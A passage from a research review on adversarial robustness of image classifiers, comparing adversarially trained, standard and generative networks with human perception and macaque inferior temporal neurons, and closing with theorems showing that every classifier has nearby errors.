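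The L-WISE groups did better on all three tests and finished training 20 to 23% sooner. They beat chance by a margin 33% larger than the control group's for colon tissue, 58% larger for moths and 72% larger for skin lesions. The gains were smaller than these percentages suggest, because the control groups were not far above chance, which was 25% for moths and skin lesions. For those two tasks, Talbot and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately.

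| Training images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 47% | 38% |
| Strengthened images, with the changes fading out | 58% | 45% |
| Strengthened images in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easy images first | 49% | 44% |
| The same selection in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| L-WISE: strengthened and easy images first | 60% | 47% |

Strengthening the images helped even without choosing easy ones. Choosing easier images and shuffling them worked about as well. The full method was not significantly more accurate than either, but it had a clearer advantage in speed.

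The learning results indirectly support the idea that an adversarially trained network can add real evidence for a category to a picture, rather than merely trick the viewer. People who trained on strengthened images did better on unaltered pictures, so the changes must have pointed them towards features useful for classifying real moths and lesions. In one species of moth, for instance, the program enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. The support is indirect because these changes were smaller than those that overturned people's answers, and they strengthened the correct category instead of a wrong one.

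People can also learn a network's simplifications from the images it alters. Large changes tended to turn all pictures of benign moles into smooth, uniform blobs, which makes the contrast with melanoma clearer but hides how varied real moles are. The skin images came mostly from people with pale skin. Talbot and colleagues warn that strengthening "melanoma" in such images might teach learners to expect the disease to look as it does on pale skin, and that researchers need to investigate this before anyone uses the method in medical training.

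## Do networks trained to resist attack draw category boundaries where people do?

Adversarially trained networks are good at finding image changes that people respond to, but their category boundaries often differ from people's. Adversarial training pushes a network's boundaries at least a minimum distance away from the training photographs. It does little to determine where they run beyond that distance, and it can misplace them if people's boundary lies closer.

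### Two opposite failures

An adversarial example usually makes a classifier change its answer although people still see the same object. A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when a picture has been altered so that people see a different object. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this second failure excessive invariance, and argue that training a classifier to resist the first can make the second worse.

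In one of their examples, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is a change with an L2 length of only 19, whereas people still recognise the bird under random noise up to a length of about 30. Training a network on this photograph with a budget of 15 offers no protection against noise of length 25, so the network may change its answer although people still see a goldfinch. A budget of 30 covers the noise, but it also covers the pineapple, and training then counts "goldfinch" as the right answer for a picture of a pineapple. No budget avoids both problems, because some harmless changes are longer than a change that replaces the object.

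A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as recognising the images. If every goldfinch picture were closer to other goldfinch pictures than to pictures of anything else, a program could classify pictures perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

They tested the argument on handwritten digits, the only images on which networks could then resist fairly large changes. For each of 100 digits, a program found the most similar example of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and made the original look more like it within a set limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. When the limit was on the number of pixels changed, at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 images, and those 55 differed from the originals by an average of only 26 pixels.

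The adversarially trained networks often missed these changes. When changing each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range led people to read a digit differently, a standard network gave the new answer for 33% of the digits, and a network adversarially trained with that limit gave it for none. The sample was small, because this version of the program changed people's answers for only about a fifth of the digits. But agreement with people also fell steadily as the training limit rose, and even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than a standard one.

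The clearest case is a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move it from the correct label. A researcher altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, and people agreed on a new digit for 88% of them. The network's label matched people's answer for only 12% of the 50. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the old label even for pictures that no longer showed the old digit.

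Ordinary test scores don't reveal this problem, because the digits in the standard collection are all centred and straightened. In that collection, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. Small changes to each pixel barely affect that number, so a network can rely on it and seem very robust. Rotating and shifting the training digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than a standard network.

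The digit experiments used budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, about twenty times the 4/255 that is common for networks trained on photographs, so they don't establish that those networks are excessively invariant within their own budgets. But the earlier results on attacked CIFAR-10 images suggest that invalid labels may already matter at 8/255.

### Images that a network treats as the same

Excessive invariance can also arise inside a network, before its final output. In colour vision research, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for networks by creating images that produce nearly the same activity in a network as a natural photograph does.

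To make a model metamer, a program records how the units at one stage of a network respond to a photograph. It then starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent until those units respond in almost the same way. In a feedforward network, all later stages also respond alike, and the network gives the same answer. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave the same answer for it as for the photograph, and the units' responses to the two matched far more closely than their responses to two random photographs.

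If a network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to name the object in its metamers. Groups of about 20 people viewed metamers and photographs and chose one of 16 categories for each image. They recognised metamers from the networks' early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. But for all ten standard networks in the first experiments, recognition fell to near chance for metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without category labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture.

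Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not, so exposure to altered images alone doesn't explain the benefit. For every network tested, people still recognised late-stage metamers less well than photographs. Having people choose from 16 categories probably made the metamers seem more recognisable than they were, since people can sometimes pick the right category for a badly distorted image.

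This improvement is compatible with the digit experiments, in which adversarial training made matters worse, because the two tests examine different images. Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes of category within the budget, where training had explicitly rewarded the network for keeping its answer. Metamers start from noise and can lie far outside the budget. Adversarial training can make a network's internal responses more like people's in general while still teaching it to ignore particular changes that people notice.

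More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution of its internal signals, and the other began with a stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. The first had much more recognisable metamers, mainly at intermediate stages.

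Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, and the metamers people recognised best were generally those other networks recognised best. Much of what a network wrongly ignores is therefore specific to that network. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), matching several networks at once could produce natural-looking, recognisable metamers even for late stages, which supports this explanation.

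Unrecognisable metamers prove that a network treats some very strange images as equivalent to a photograph, but not that most of the equivalents are strange. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without following gradients and, for the late stages of standard networks, found equivalent images that other networks recognised far better than they recognised metamers. Individual people might also have strange equivalents of their own, but nobody can compute these without access to the person's brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have such equivalents, because changes to a network's training and design made them less common.

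### Images that make two networks disagree

People can fail to recognise a metamer without seeing anything else in it, so the test doesn't show directly where they would draw the line between two categories. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, looked for that line by generating images on which two networks confidently disagree. To make network A answer 3 and network B answer 7, a program started from noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the score

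c(x) = min { p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3) }

where p_A(3) is the probability that network A gives to the image x containing a 3. Because the score equals the smallest of the four values, it is high only when each network is confident of its own digit and confident that the other is absent. The experimenters don't need to assume a correct label in advance. Whatever people see, at least one of the networks disagrees with them.

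Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 such images and 100 ordinary digits. In a second experiment, 60 people rated images made with seven models trained on small colour photographs. The models that best predicted the ratings had learned what each category looks like, as well as how to tell categories apart. For digits, the best predictor was a generative model, which calculates how well each digit could account for the whole image. For colour photographs, the best was a hybrid that had learned both to label images and to estimate how likely an image is to occur.

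On colour photographs, adversarially trained networks ranked next, ahead of the standard ones. On the controversial images alone, the adversarially trained networks did not differ significantly from the hybrid. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

People saw nothing recognizable in many of the images made with two ordinary classifiers. A network that confidently labels such an image a 7 is wrong, but the image is little help in finding where people draw the line between 3 and 7. Testing that properly requires images that people can classify.

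### Four adversarially trained networks and 60 people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues obtained such pictures for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in November 2026. They searched among the pictures that BigGAN, an image generator, could produce, rather than adjusting pixels freely. BigGAN turns a list of numbers into an image that looks roughly like an ImageNet photograph. An evolutionary search tried 22 variants of the list at a time and moved towards those whose images two networks assigned to different categories with the highest confidence.

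The researchers used two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained on ImageNet to resist attacks that change each pixel value by at most 4/255. For each of the six possible pairs of networks, the search covered every ordered combination of two categories from a list of four animals, such as a lion and a golden retriever, and four vehicles, such as a race car and a container ship. This gave 56 combinations per pair of networks, with three images for each combination, for a total of 1,008 images.

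Each image was shown to ten of the 60 participants, who chose between the two categories without a time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows what percentage of individual answers each source of predictions matched.

| Prediction | Agreement with a person's answer |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images designed with it | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four networks, on images designed with two others | 64.6–72.0% |
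| Average of 17 further adversarially trained networks | 67.3% |
| Another person | 81.3% |
| Majority of the nine other people, on the images in the first row | 85.0–86.8% |

Much of the first row, which looks like the most damning result, follows from the design. When two networks disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them matches a person's answer. If they always disagree, their scores must add up to 100%, so the average across all four networks had to be 50%, however well or badly they matched people in general. Two excellent weather forecasters would also average 50% if someone compared them only on days when they disagreed about whether it would rain.

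No single network matched people's choices clearly better than the others. In each pair, people sided with one network on 42.1% to 57.9% of trials, and no pair differed significantly from an even split. To check whether one network could have done better, Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one network's preferences, with enough randomness to reproduce the real participants' disagreements. That network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated answers on images designed with it. If one network had matched the real participants this well, the other three would have averaged about 38%.

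Taking confidence into account changed little. When people said they were certain, the four networks still matched only 48.0% to 52.6% of their answers. Giving more weight to confident choices showed a weak relationship between people's answers and those of the two convolutional networks, but no statistically significant relationship for the transformers.

Clear disagreements were also easy to find. The planned eight searches per combination found 991 of the 1,008 images, and a few more searches found the rest. People mostly agreed on what the images showed, so each of the four networks must give many answers that most people would reject.

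The 17 further networks provide a fairer comparison because nobody had used them to design or select the images. Their agreement with people was therefore not forced towards 50%, and could have been as high as the agreement between people. It ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% for individual networks, and was on average 14 percentage points lower than the agreement between two people. The networks agreed with one another on only 67.2% of images, about as often as they agreed with people. Neither larger networks nor those that better resisted attack agreed with people significantly more often.

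This comparison also addresses the possibility that each person has private weaknesses that nobody can target, because the images targeted neither the participants nor the 17 networks, and the gap remained. The gap may still be larger than on ordinary pictures, because the 17 networks were trained in broadly similar ways to the four that the search was designed to divide, and may share some of their weaknesses. The researchers left out only seven leading networks that were among those four or closely related to them.

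Adversarial training could have succeeded at its own task and still produced these results. A budget of 4/255 is tiny compared with the typical distance between two photographs, so training controls a network's answers only in a small region around each photograph. The generated pictures did not have to lie in any of those regions. The results are also compatible with the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, in which changes computed using an adversarially trained network shifted people's answers. A network can use some of the same evidence for "dog" as people do and still weigh it differently when a picture also contains evidence for "frog".

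All 21 networks had adversarial training, so the experiment can't show whether this training moved their boundaries closer to people's. The earlier results on small colour photographs suggest that it helps. The networks also differed in several ways, and the researchers had only one trained copy of each, so they could not tell what caused the differences in their results. All of the networks came from research on L-infinity perturbations with a budget of 4/255, and networks trained for other kinds of robustness might give different results.

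*Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) used a generator to make series of pictures that change gradually from one category to another. People switched answers closer to the midpoint of a series than classifiers did, although the midpoint depended on measurements from another network, CLIP. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from how classifiers learn and how much from the generated pictures. BigGAN's pictures might also contain oddities that people overlook but that affect networks trained on real photographs.

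### Would a generative classifier be closer to people?

Reznik and colleagues suggest using generative classifiers, which learn what the images in each category look like. An ordinary classifier can do well in training by using any feature that separates dogs from cats, so it doesn't have to learn what else a dog picture should contain. A generative classifier has to account for the whole picture, which might also guide its answers on images unlike those it was trained on.

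Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, built such classifiers from programs that make pictures from text. Two of these, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a picture, the researchers added noise to it and had the model reconstruct it once for each category, using a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The category whose reconstruction came closest to the original was the answer:

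ŷ = argmin_k E_(ε,t) [ w_t ‖x − x̃(x_t, y_k, t)‖² ]

Here x is the picture, x_t is the same picture with an amount t of random noise ε added, and x̃ is the reconstruction for category y_k. The average is over many random draws and amounts of noise, with weights w_t that are larger for lighter noise. Stable Diffusion makes the comparison on a compressed version of the picture. The method is too slow for practical use because the model must reconstruct the picture repeatedly for every category.

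On the 17 sets of altered images from 2021, Imagen and Stable Diffusion were almost as accurate as people, although neither had been trained as a classifier. Imagen's mistakes, measured by error consistency, were also more like people's than any earlier model's were. But both models were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and Imagen was poor at recognising images with only fine detail.

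It is less clear that learning to generate images was responsible. Wolff and colleagues found that blurring the input brings an ordinary classifier's mistakes even closer to people's. Jaini and colleagues also trained a standard ResNet-50 with the kind of noise that diffusion models learn to remove, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. When the test images were noisy too, its shape bias reached 78%, but its accuracy fell from 56% to 43% and its mistakes became less like people's. Noise can therefore explain much of Imagen's shape bias, but not its other results.

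Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They trained 11 versions of one network design, changing only how much the training rewarded correct labels and how much it rewarded learning what images look like (the generative part). On each of six tests, including error consistency and judgements of how glossy a surface looks, a mixture of the two came closest to people. The best generative share ranged from about 30% to 80%, depending on the test.

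When Chang Ortega and colleagues kept the design fixed, the network trained only on labels did better on the gloss test than the purely generative one, although an earlier study had taken that test as evidence for generative learning. The purely generative network was at a disadvantage on some of the other tests because it had never learned to assign categories. The results are therefore better evidence for adding some generative training to a classifier than for a general rule that balance is best. Even the best mixtures had lower error consistency with people than Imagen did.

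In an interview for *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, 2026), Kriegeskorte draws the stronger conclusion that generative computations play an important role in human visual recognition. His experiments with Golan and Raju are consistent with this, but the successful models differed from the others in more than one way, and no model fully predicted people's answers.

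Generative models have not replaced adversarial training as a defence. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) cites evidence that diffusion-based classifiers can resist attacks, but notes that the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, rely on adversarial training. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), researchers trained small classifiers on the internal features of existing diffusion models. The classifiers gained some robustness with little compute, but were less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks on both clean and attacked images.

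When Reznik and colleagues published their results, nobody had tested whether generative classifiers draw boundaries between ImageNet categories closer to where people draw them. Jaini and colleagues used images that were not designed to expose any model's weaknesses. To test the question directly, researchers could search for pictures that a generative classifier and an adversarially trained network label differently, and ask people which label is right.

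## How stable are the neurons behind object recognition?

Small groups of neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex react strongly to image changes much smaller than those needed to change people's answers. Tested one at a time, these groups are about as easy to disturb as the units of an adversarially trained network. The monkey's perception could still be robust, because recognition may depend on the combined activity of many neurons.

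### Attacking 21 recording sites

Guo and colleagues recorded from one macaque with two grids of electrodes in its inferior temporal cortex. An electrode usually picks up several neighbouring neurons at once, so they report results for 21 "sites" rather than for single cells. The monkey only had to keep its gaze steady while images appeared for 100 milliseconds each, separated by a grey screen. The researchers counted the electrical spikes at each site from 70 to 170 milliseconds after an image appeared.

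To design perturbations, the researchers modeled the sites by adding a layer to an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The layer turned the network's internal activity into 21 predicted responses, and on the first day it was still random. For each site and photograph, a program searched for one change that would raise the predicted response and another that would lower it, and the researchers kept the one with the larger predicted effect. They showed the monkey the clean and perturbed images on six days, refining the model between sessions.

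They measured the sensitivity of site i at a perturbation budget ε as

s̃_i(ε) = E_x [ max_(‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε) |r_i(x) − r_i(x + δ)| ] / σ_i

Here r_i(x) is the site's response to a clean image x, δ is the perturbation, E_x is the average over images, and σ_i is the standard deviation of the site's response across clean images. Dividing by σ_i puts spikes per second and the arbitrary units of a network on the same scale. For example, if σ_i is 40 spikes per second and perturbations shift the site's response by 60 on average, its sensitivity is 1.5.

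### Neurons compared with network units

Guo and colleagues applied the same formula to the units just before the final category scores in three networks. Perturbations moved the units of a standard ResNet-50 by more than ten times their normal variation, and the neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive as those units. But the units of the other two networks, which were adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3, were slightly less sensitive than the neural sites.

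The neural figures are lower bounds, because the researchers could test only perturbations derived from their imperfect model. They also averaged cautiously, counting a change as positive only when it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted and subtracting it otherwise. Neural responses are noisy, so adding up the size of every difference would have counted noise as an effect.

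Better attacks would make the neurons look less stable. That could only strengthen the finding that adversarially trained units are at least as stable as the neurons, but it would shrink the neurons' tenfold advantage over standard units, so the first comparison is more secure. Both comparisons rest on data from one monkey, although all 21 sites responded more strongly as the perturbations grew.

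### Changing what a site prefers

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its preferred category, the kind of image that makes it fire most. Guo and colleagues found the most and least preferred of ImageNet's 1,000 categories for each site, then altered images from the least preferred category to make the site fire more. At one site, the least preferred category was a breed of dog, and changes with an L2 length of 2.5 were enough to make the site fire as much to pictures of these dogs as to pictures from its preferred category. The average length needed across sites was 4.0.

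Images from non-preferred categories, altered by a change of length 10, drove 17 sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for clean images from the sites' preferred categories. The altered images usually did not look like the preferred category. In the earlier experiments on people's reports, changes of about this length led people to name the intended animal only about 10% of the time.

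The sites even responded to changes with a length of 1, which people can barely detect. When 50 people saw two pictures in quick succession and judged whether they were identical, they were right on 51% of trials with such changes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 97.4% of the time when the two pictures were entirely different, so they were paying attention.

Guo and colleagues describe an apparent paradox in which primate perception seems robust even though the neurons behind it are surprisingly sensitive. They suggest that perception may be less robust than it seems, or that the brain corrects the errors by combining signals from many neurons, either in the inferior temporal cortex or in a later area.

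### Can unstable neurons support stable perception?

In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply that there is a paradox only if a few neurons are enough to signal an object's category. If a small change can reverse a site's preference without fooling the monkey, the category must depend on a larger population. They also argue that robust individual neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

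As a simplified example, suppose a brain distinguishes dogs from cats by averaging the responses of 100 neurons, and the average must shift by 0.5 standard deviations to change the answer. A perturbation that shifts one neuron alone by 3 standard deviations moves the average by only 0.03, so the answer stays the same. A perturbation that shifts every neuron by 0.5 in the wrong direction changes the answer, although no single neuron has changed much.

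Guo and colleagues designed each perturbation to disturb one site, so their results do not establish how easily an attacker could change the signal from the whole population. The results are still relevant to perception because they show that some very small image changes survive about six stages of processing and reach an area that supports object recognition. If those changes do not affect what the monkey sees, the way the brain combines or reads out these neurons' signals must prevent it. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the monkey was not fooled, but nobody tested this.

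In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) later targeted several sites together, typically about ten, across six experiments with three monkeys. They recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs on one day, fitted an adversarially trained network to those responses overnight, and tested altered versions of new photographs the next day.

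One experiment tried to raise the activity of a single site while leaving six neighbouring sites unchanged. One target site fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second across 50 clean photographs. It averaged 514 with the altered photographs, while the changes at the other sites were typically close to zero, as in the first half of the example above.

In other experiments, the researchers tried to raise activity at several of ten sites together, in chosen proportions. The altered images shifted activity by an average of 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction. This was 2.6 times the unintended shift, or 4.9 times after averaging over images, because unintended shifts in different directions partly cancelled out. These ratios overstate how precise the control was, since they use the typical unintended shift per direction. Activity across ten sites can vary in nine independent directions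 besides the intended one, so the total unintended shift for one image was √9 = 3 times as large, or about 3 standard deviations.

If researchers can push activity at ten sites in a chosen direction, they might be able to push a larger population of neurons towards the wrong category, which would be the more dangerous attack in the example. But the inferior temporal cortex has roughly 10 million neurons, and control over ten sites may not extend to all of them. The monkeys also did not report what they saw. The altered photographs looked almost unchanged to the researchers, who suggest that many different patterns of activity in this area may correspond to the same perception.

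### Some models control neurons better than others

How sensitive neurons appear depends on the model researchers use to design the images. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. They fitted both models to responses to 800 photographs, recorded from face-selective areas in two monkeys. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

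The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs, making 11 versions of each that were meant to raise or lower a site's activity in regular steps. They tested the five most reliable sites in each monkey. The table gives the average correlation between the intended and measured responses, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model used to design the images | First monkey | Second monkey |
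|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |

A larger set of experiments gave similar results. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025) describes recordings from two intermediate visual areas and the inferior temporal cortex in five macaques, with images designed using ten networks. Most of the networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well, but the adversarially trained ones consistently controlled the neurons. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports that a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues also found stronger control with adversarially trained models. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that accurate predictions do not ensure control.

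An experiment that uses a standard network to design attacks on neurons could therefore make the neurons look more stable than they are. These results also suggest that adversarially trained networks and neurons respond to some of the same features, but the two may not have the same category boundaries.

In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) applied a similar test to models of the human brain. They used existing functional MRI scans, which track changes in blood flow, from four people who had each seen the same 1,000 images three times. They fitted 14 networks, along with adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, to activity in areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. They then attacked these models with altered images nearly two million times, but did not show those images to anyone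 in a scanner.

With an L2 budget of 5, the attacks changed the predictions of most standard models greatly and those of adversarially trained models much less. Attacks on one standard model had little effect on others. When McNeal and Ratan Murty allowed larger changes, attacks on adversarially trained models also affected other models and often altered meaningful parts of the picture. For instance, attacks that raised the predicted response of the face area made images look more face-like.

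The researchers treat the standard models' sensitivity as a difference from the brain, because pilot tests suggested that people could not see changes of this size. But the monkey recordings show that neurons can respond to changes people barely notice. Functional MRI combines the activity of many neurons, so its signal could be steadier than that of a single site, but these simulations can't show whether it is. McNeal and Ratan Murty say their predictions still need testing in real brains.

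### Measuring neurons and behaviour together

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, tested the same altered images on neurons and on behaviour, but in different species. They recorded from face-selective areas in two monkeys that only viewed the images, and asked people online to categorise the same images. They trained a classifier on the combined activity of the recorded neurons to decide which category it indicated, so their neural results concern a small population rather than single sites.

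The researchers tried to make human faces look like monkey faces and vice versa, and to make patterns of noise look like human faces. They made some images by blending in a picture from the target category, and others with a network that had learned to translate between the two categories. They also designed images with a model fitted to 22 neurons from one of the monkeys. The table shows the highest success rates at the largest budget.

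| Intended change | Monkey neurons | People |
|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% | about 64% |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% | 77% |
| Noise to human face | 91% | 94% |

The neural result in the middle row is hard to interpret because general damage to the image, such as blur, also often made the classifier answer "human". In the first row, the images designed with the neural model worked best on people but changed the classifier's answer for only 19% of images. People's answers changed more often than the signal from the recorded neurons, which is the reverse of what Guo and colleagues' results might suggest. However, the recordings covered few neurons, and the monkeys and people may have differed in how they distinguish the two kinds of face.

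Images that strongly affected the neurons also tended to affect people, and the correlation was about as high as the differences between individuals allowed. Images designed to fool a group of 14 standard networks barely affected the neurons or people. For the two changes between human and monkey faces, the networks' threshold, measured as the average squared change per pixel, was more than 100 times lower than that of people or monkey neurons. In terms of L2 length, people needed changes about 19 times as large as the networks did for human faces and 11 times as large for monkey faces. Yuan and colleagues say the ratio is probably too high, since they could find the best attacks on networks much more easily.

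Their budgets were also larger than those used by Guo and colleagues, with L2 lengths of about 21 to 43 when measured as changes to colour images. The results therefore do not show whether changes of length 10 or less can alter both neural population signals and behaviour.

In *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) scanned three people while they judged whether pictures showed animals. The pictures were 40 ordinary photographs, 40 slightly altered versions that AlexNet misclassified, and 40 noise-like images that it confidently gave the original labels. In the early visual areas, the altered photographs produced activity similar to the originals and the noise-like images did not, which matched what people see. But the researchers designed the images to fool AlexNet, so we can infer little from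 the steady brain activity about attacks designed for the brain.

Changing the activity of neurons in the high-level visual cortex can change what a monkey reports. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a model to choose patterns of electrical stimulation for this region in two macaques performing a recognition task. The predicted changes in behaviour correlated strongly with the actual ones, although the model overestimated their size. The effect of stimulation may depend on what other neurons are doing. In an earlier study, *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?*, a monkey's ability to detect direct stimulation of the inferior temporal cortex depended on the image it was viewing, and was worst when there was no image.

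To find out whether fragile neurons make perception fragile, researchers would need to record from many sites while a monkey categorises altered images. Some alterations should target single sites and others the population's category signal, with the same L2 limits for both. Researchers would also need to refine the alterations over several days using both the monkey's choices and its neural responses. If responses at single sites changed but the population signal and the choices did not, combining neurons would explain the monkey's robustness. If the population signal also changed but the choices did not, later areas would probably be correcting it, or the researchers would have misjudged how the brain reads the signal. If the choices changed too, the monkey's perception would be less robust than it seems.

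## Must every visual classifier, including the brain, have weak points?

Every rule that sorts images into categories has boundaries where its answer changes. Researchers have proved that for any fixed rule, including one based on a person's answers, most possible images lie close to such a boundary. But the proofs concern noisy images or all possible combinations of pixel values, so they don't show whether people have weak points near ordinary photographs.

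### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

If a classifier gets some randomly noisy images wrong, most of the noisy images it gets right must be very close to ones it gets wrong, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explained in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose a colour photograph has 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, we add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value, and the classifier gets 1% of the resulting images wrong. (Some values will fall outside the 0–1 range, but we ignore this here.) The squared changes average 0.01, so they add up to about 1,505, and the L2 length of the noise is about √1,505, or 39.

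In the simplest case, the boundary is flat and all the errors lie beyond it. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry an image across. In any single direction, the noise is a normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its total length is 39 only because there are 150,528 independent directions. A normally distributed number is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average 1% of the time, so a 1% error rate means the boundary is 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.233 from the clean photograph. Half of the noisy images are even closer to the boundary or already across it, because their noise points towards it.

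Real boundaries have complicated shapes, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers them all. Picture the noisy images as a cloud and the errors as a region that contains 1% of it. Then extend that region by a fixed distance in every direction. According to the theorem, the extended region takes in the least of the cloud when the original boundary is flat. An extension of 0.233 takes in half of the cloud in the flat case, so it takes in at least half in every other case. If μ is the error rate, σ the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, then

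median distance to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) = 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233

At least half of the noisy images therefore lie within a distance of about 0.23 from an image that the classifier gets wrong. The noise is about 167 times as long as that. Changing about 3,500 of the values by one brightness step each would move an image this far. The formula does not include the number of pixels, so the distance stays the same in a larger image, even though the noise gets longer.

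Ford and colleagues attacked several networks and found errors about as far from the starting image as they would be if the boundary were flat, even when they started from clean photographs. For example, one network classified 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be 0.246 from the clean photograph, and an attack found one at 0.189. Adversarial examples at these distances therefore don't require strangely shaped boundaries.

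The argument also implies that a classifier's errors can be kept far from noisy images only if errors in noise are extremely rare, which is difficult to achieve. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy versions of small colour photographs classified 99.9% of its training images correctly, but only 77.5% of new images with the same amount of noise.

### Does this apply to people?

People make mistakes on noisy pictures too, but the inequality applies only to a fixed decision rule, which always gives the same answer to the same image. People's answers vary, and some of their errors are lapses, such as pressing the wrong button, so a person who is wrong on 1% of trials might not be consistently wrong about any particular image.

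One solution is to define a person's answer as the one they would give most often over many viewings. This would remove most lapses, but even a tiny remaining error rate would matter. If one noisy image in a million still misled the person, half of the noisy images would lie within 0.48 of an error. At one in a billion, the distance would be 0.60. However, such an error could be an image that the person gets right 49% of the time, next to one that they get right 51% of the time, and that pair would hardly count as an adversarial example.

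The eye's limited resolution doesn't invalidate the argument, because the eye and brain together still turn pixel values into answers. But the eye discards some of the noise, which probably makes errors rarer.

The inequality doesn't limit how far a clean photograph can be from the nearest error. For example, an observer might fail only when the noise is among the strongest 1%. The noise adds up over so many values that its length is almost always between 38.6 and 39.0, so a typical noisy image would be only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, while the clean photograph would be about 39 from one. The networks in the study did not behave this way, but people might. So far, experimenters have needed changes with a length of about 30 to overturn most of people's answers.

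The existence of a nearby error doesn't mean that anyone can find it. Even for a network whose weights are known, computing the exact distance to the nearest error is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. To find a person's errors, experimenters have to rely on perturbations that transfer from machines, but the argument doesn't imply that a person's nearest errors are the same as a machine's.

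### A limit for all classifiers

Dai and Gifford (2021) proved a more general result in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*. Their theorem applies to any fixed rule that gives one label to each image that a file of a given size can hold. It covers every category that contains at least one image but no more than half of all possible images, which leaves out at most one non-empty category.

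Suppose the images are n pixels wide and high, with h colour values per pixel. For any positive number c, the share of images in such a category that keep their label under every change to 2 + c√h × n values is less than

2e^(−2c²)

For a colour image 224 pixels wide and high, setting c to 1.63 means that, for at least 99% of the images in the category, changing some set of at most about 634 of the 150,528 values is enough to change the label. A related bound for ordinary files with 256 brightness levels gives a change with an L2 length of about 6.3. Two randomly generated images are typically about 158 apart by the same measure.

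To prove the main result, Dai and Gifford treated each image as a point and linked any two images that differ in only one value. If more than 1% of a category's images could withstand 634 changes, every image within 634 links of them would also belong to the category. But a set of points in this arrangement grows so quickly as its neighbours are added that it would become larger than the whole category, which is impossible.

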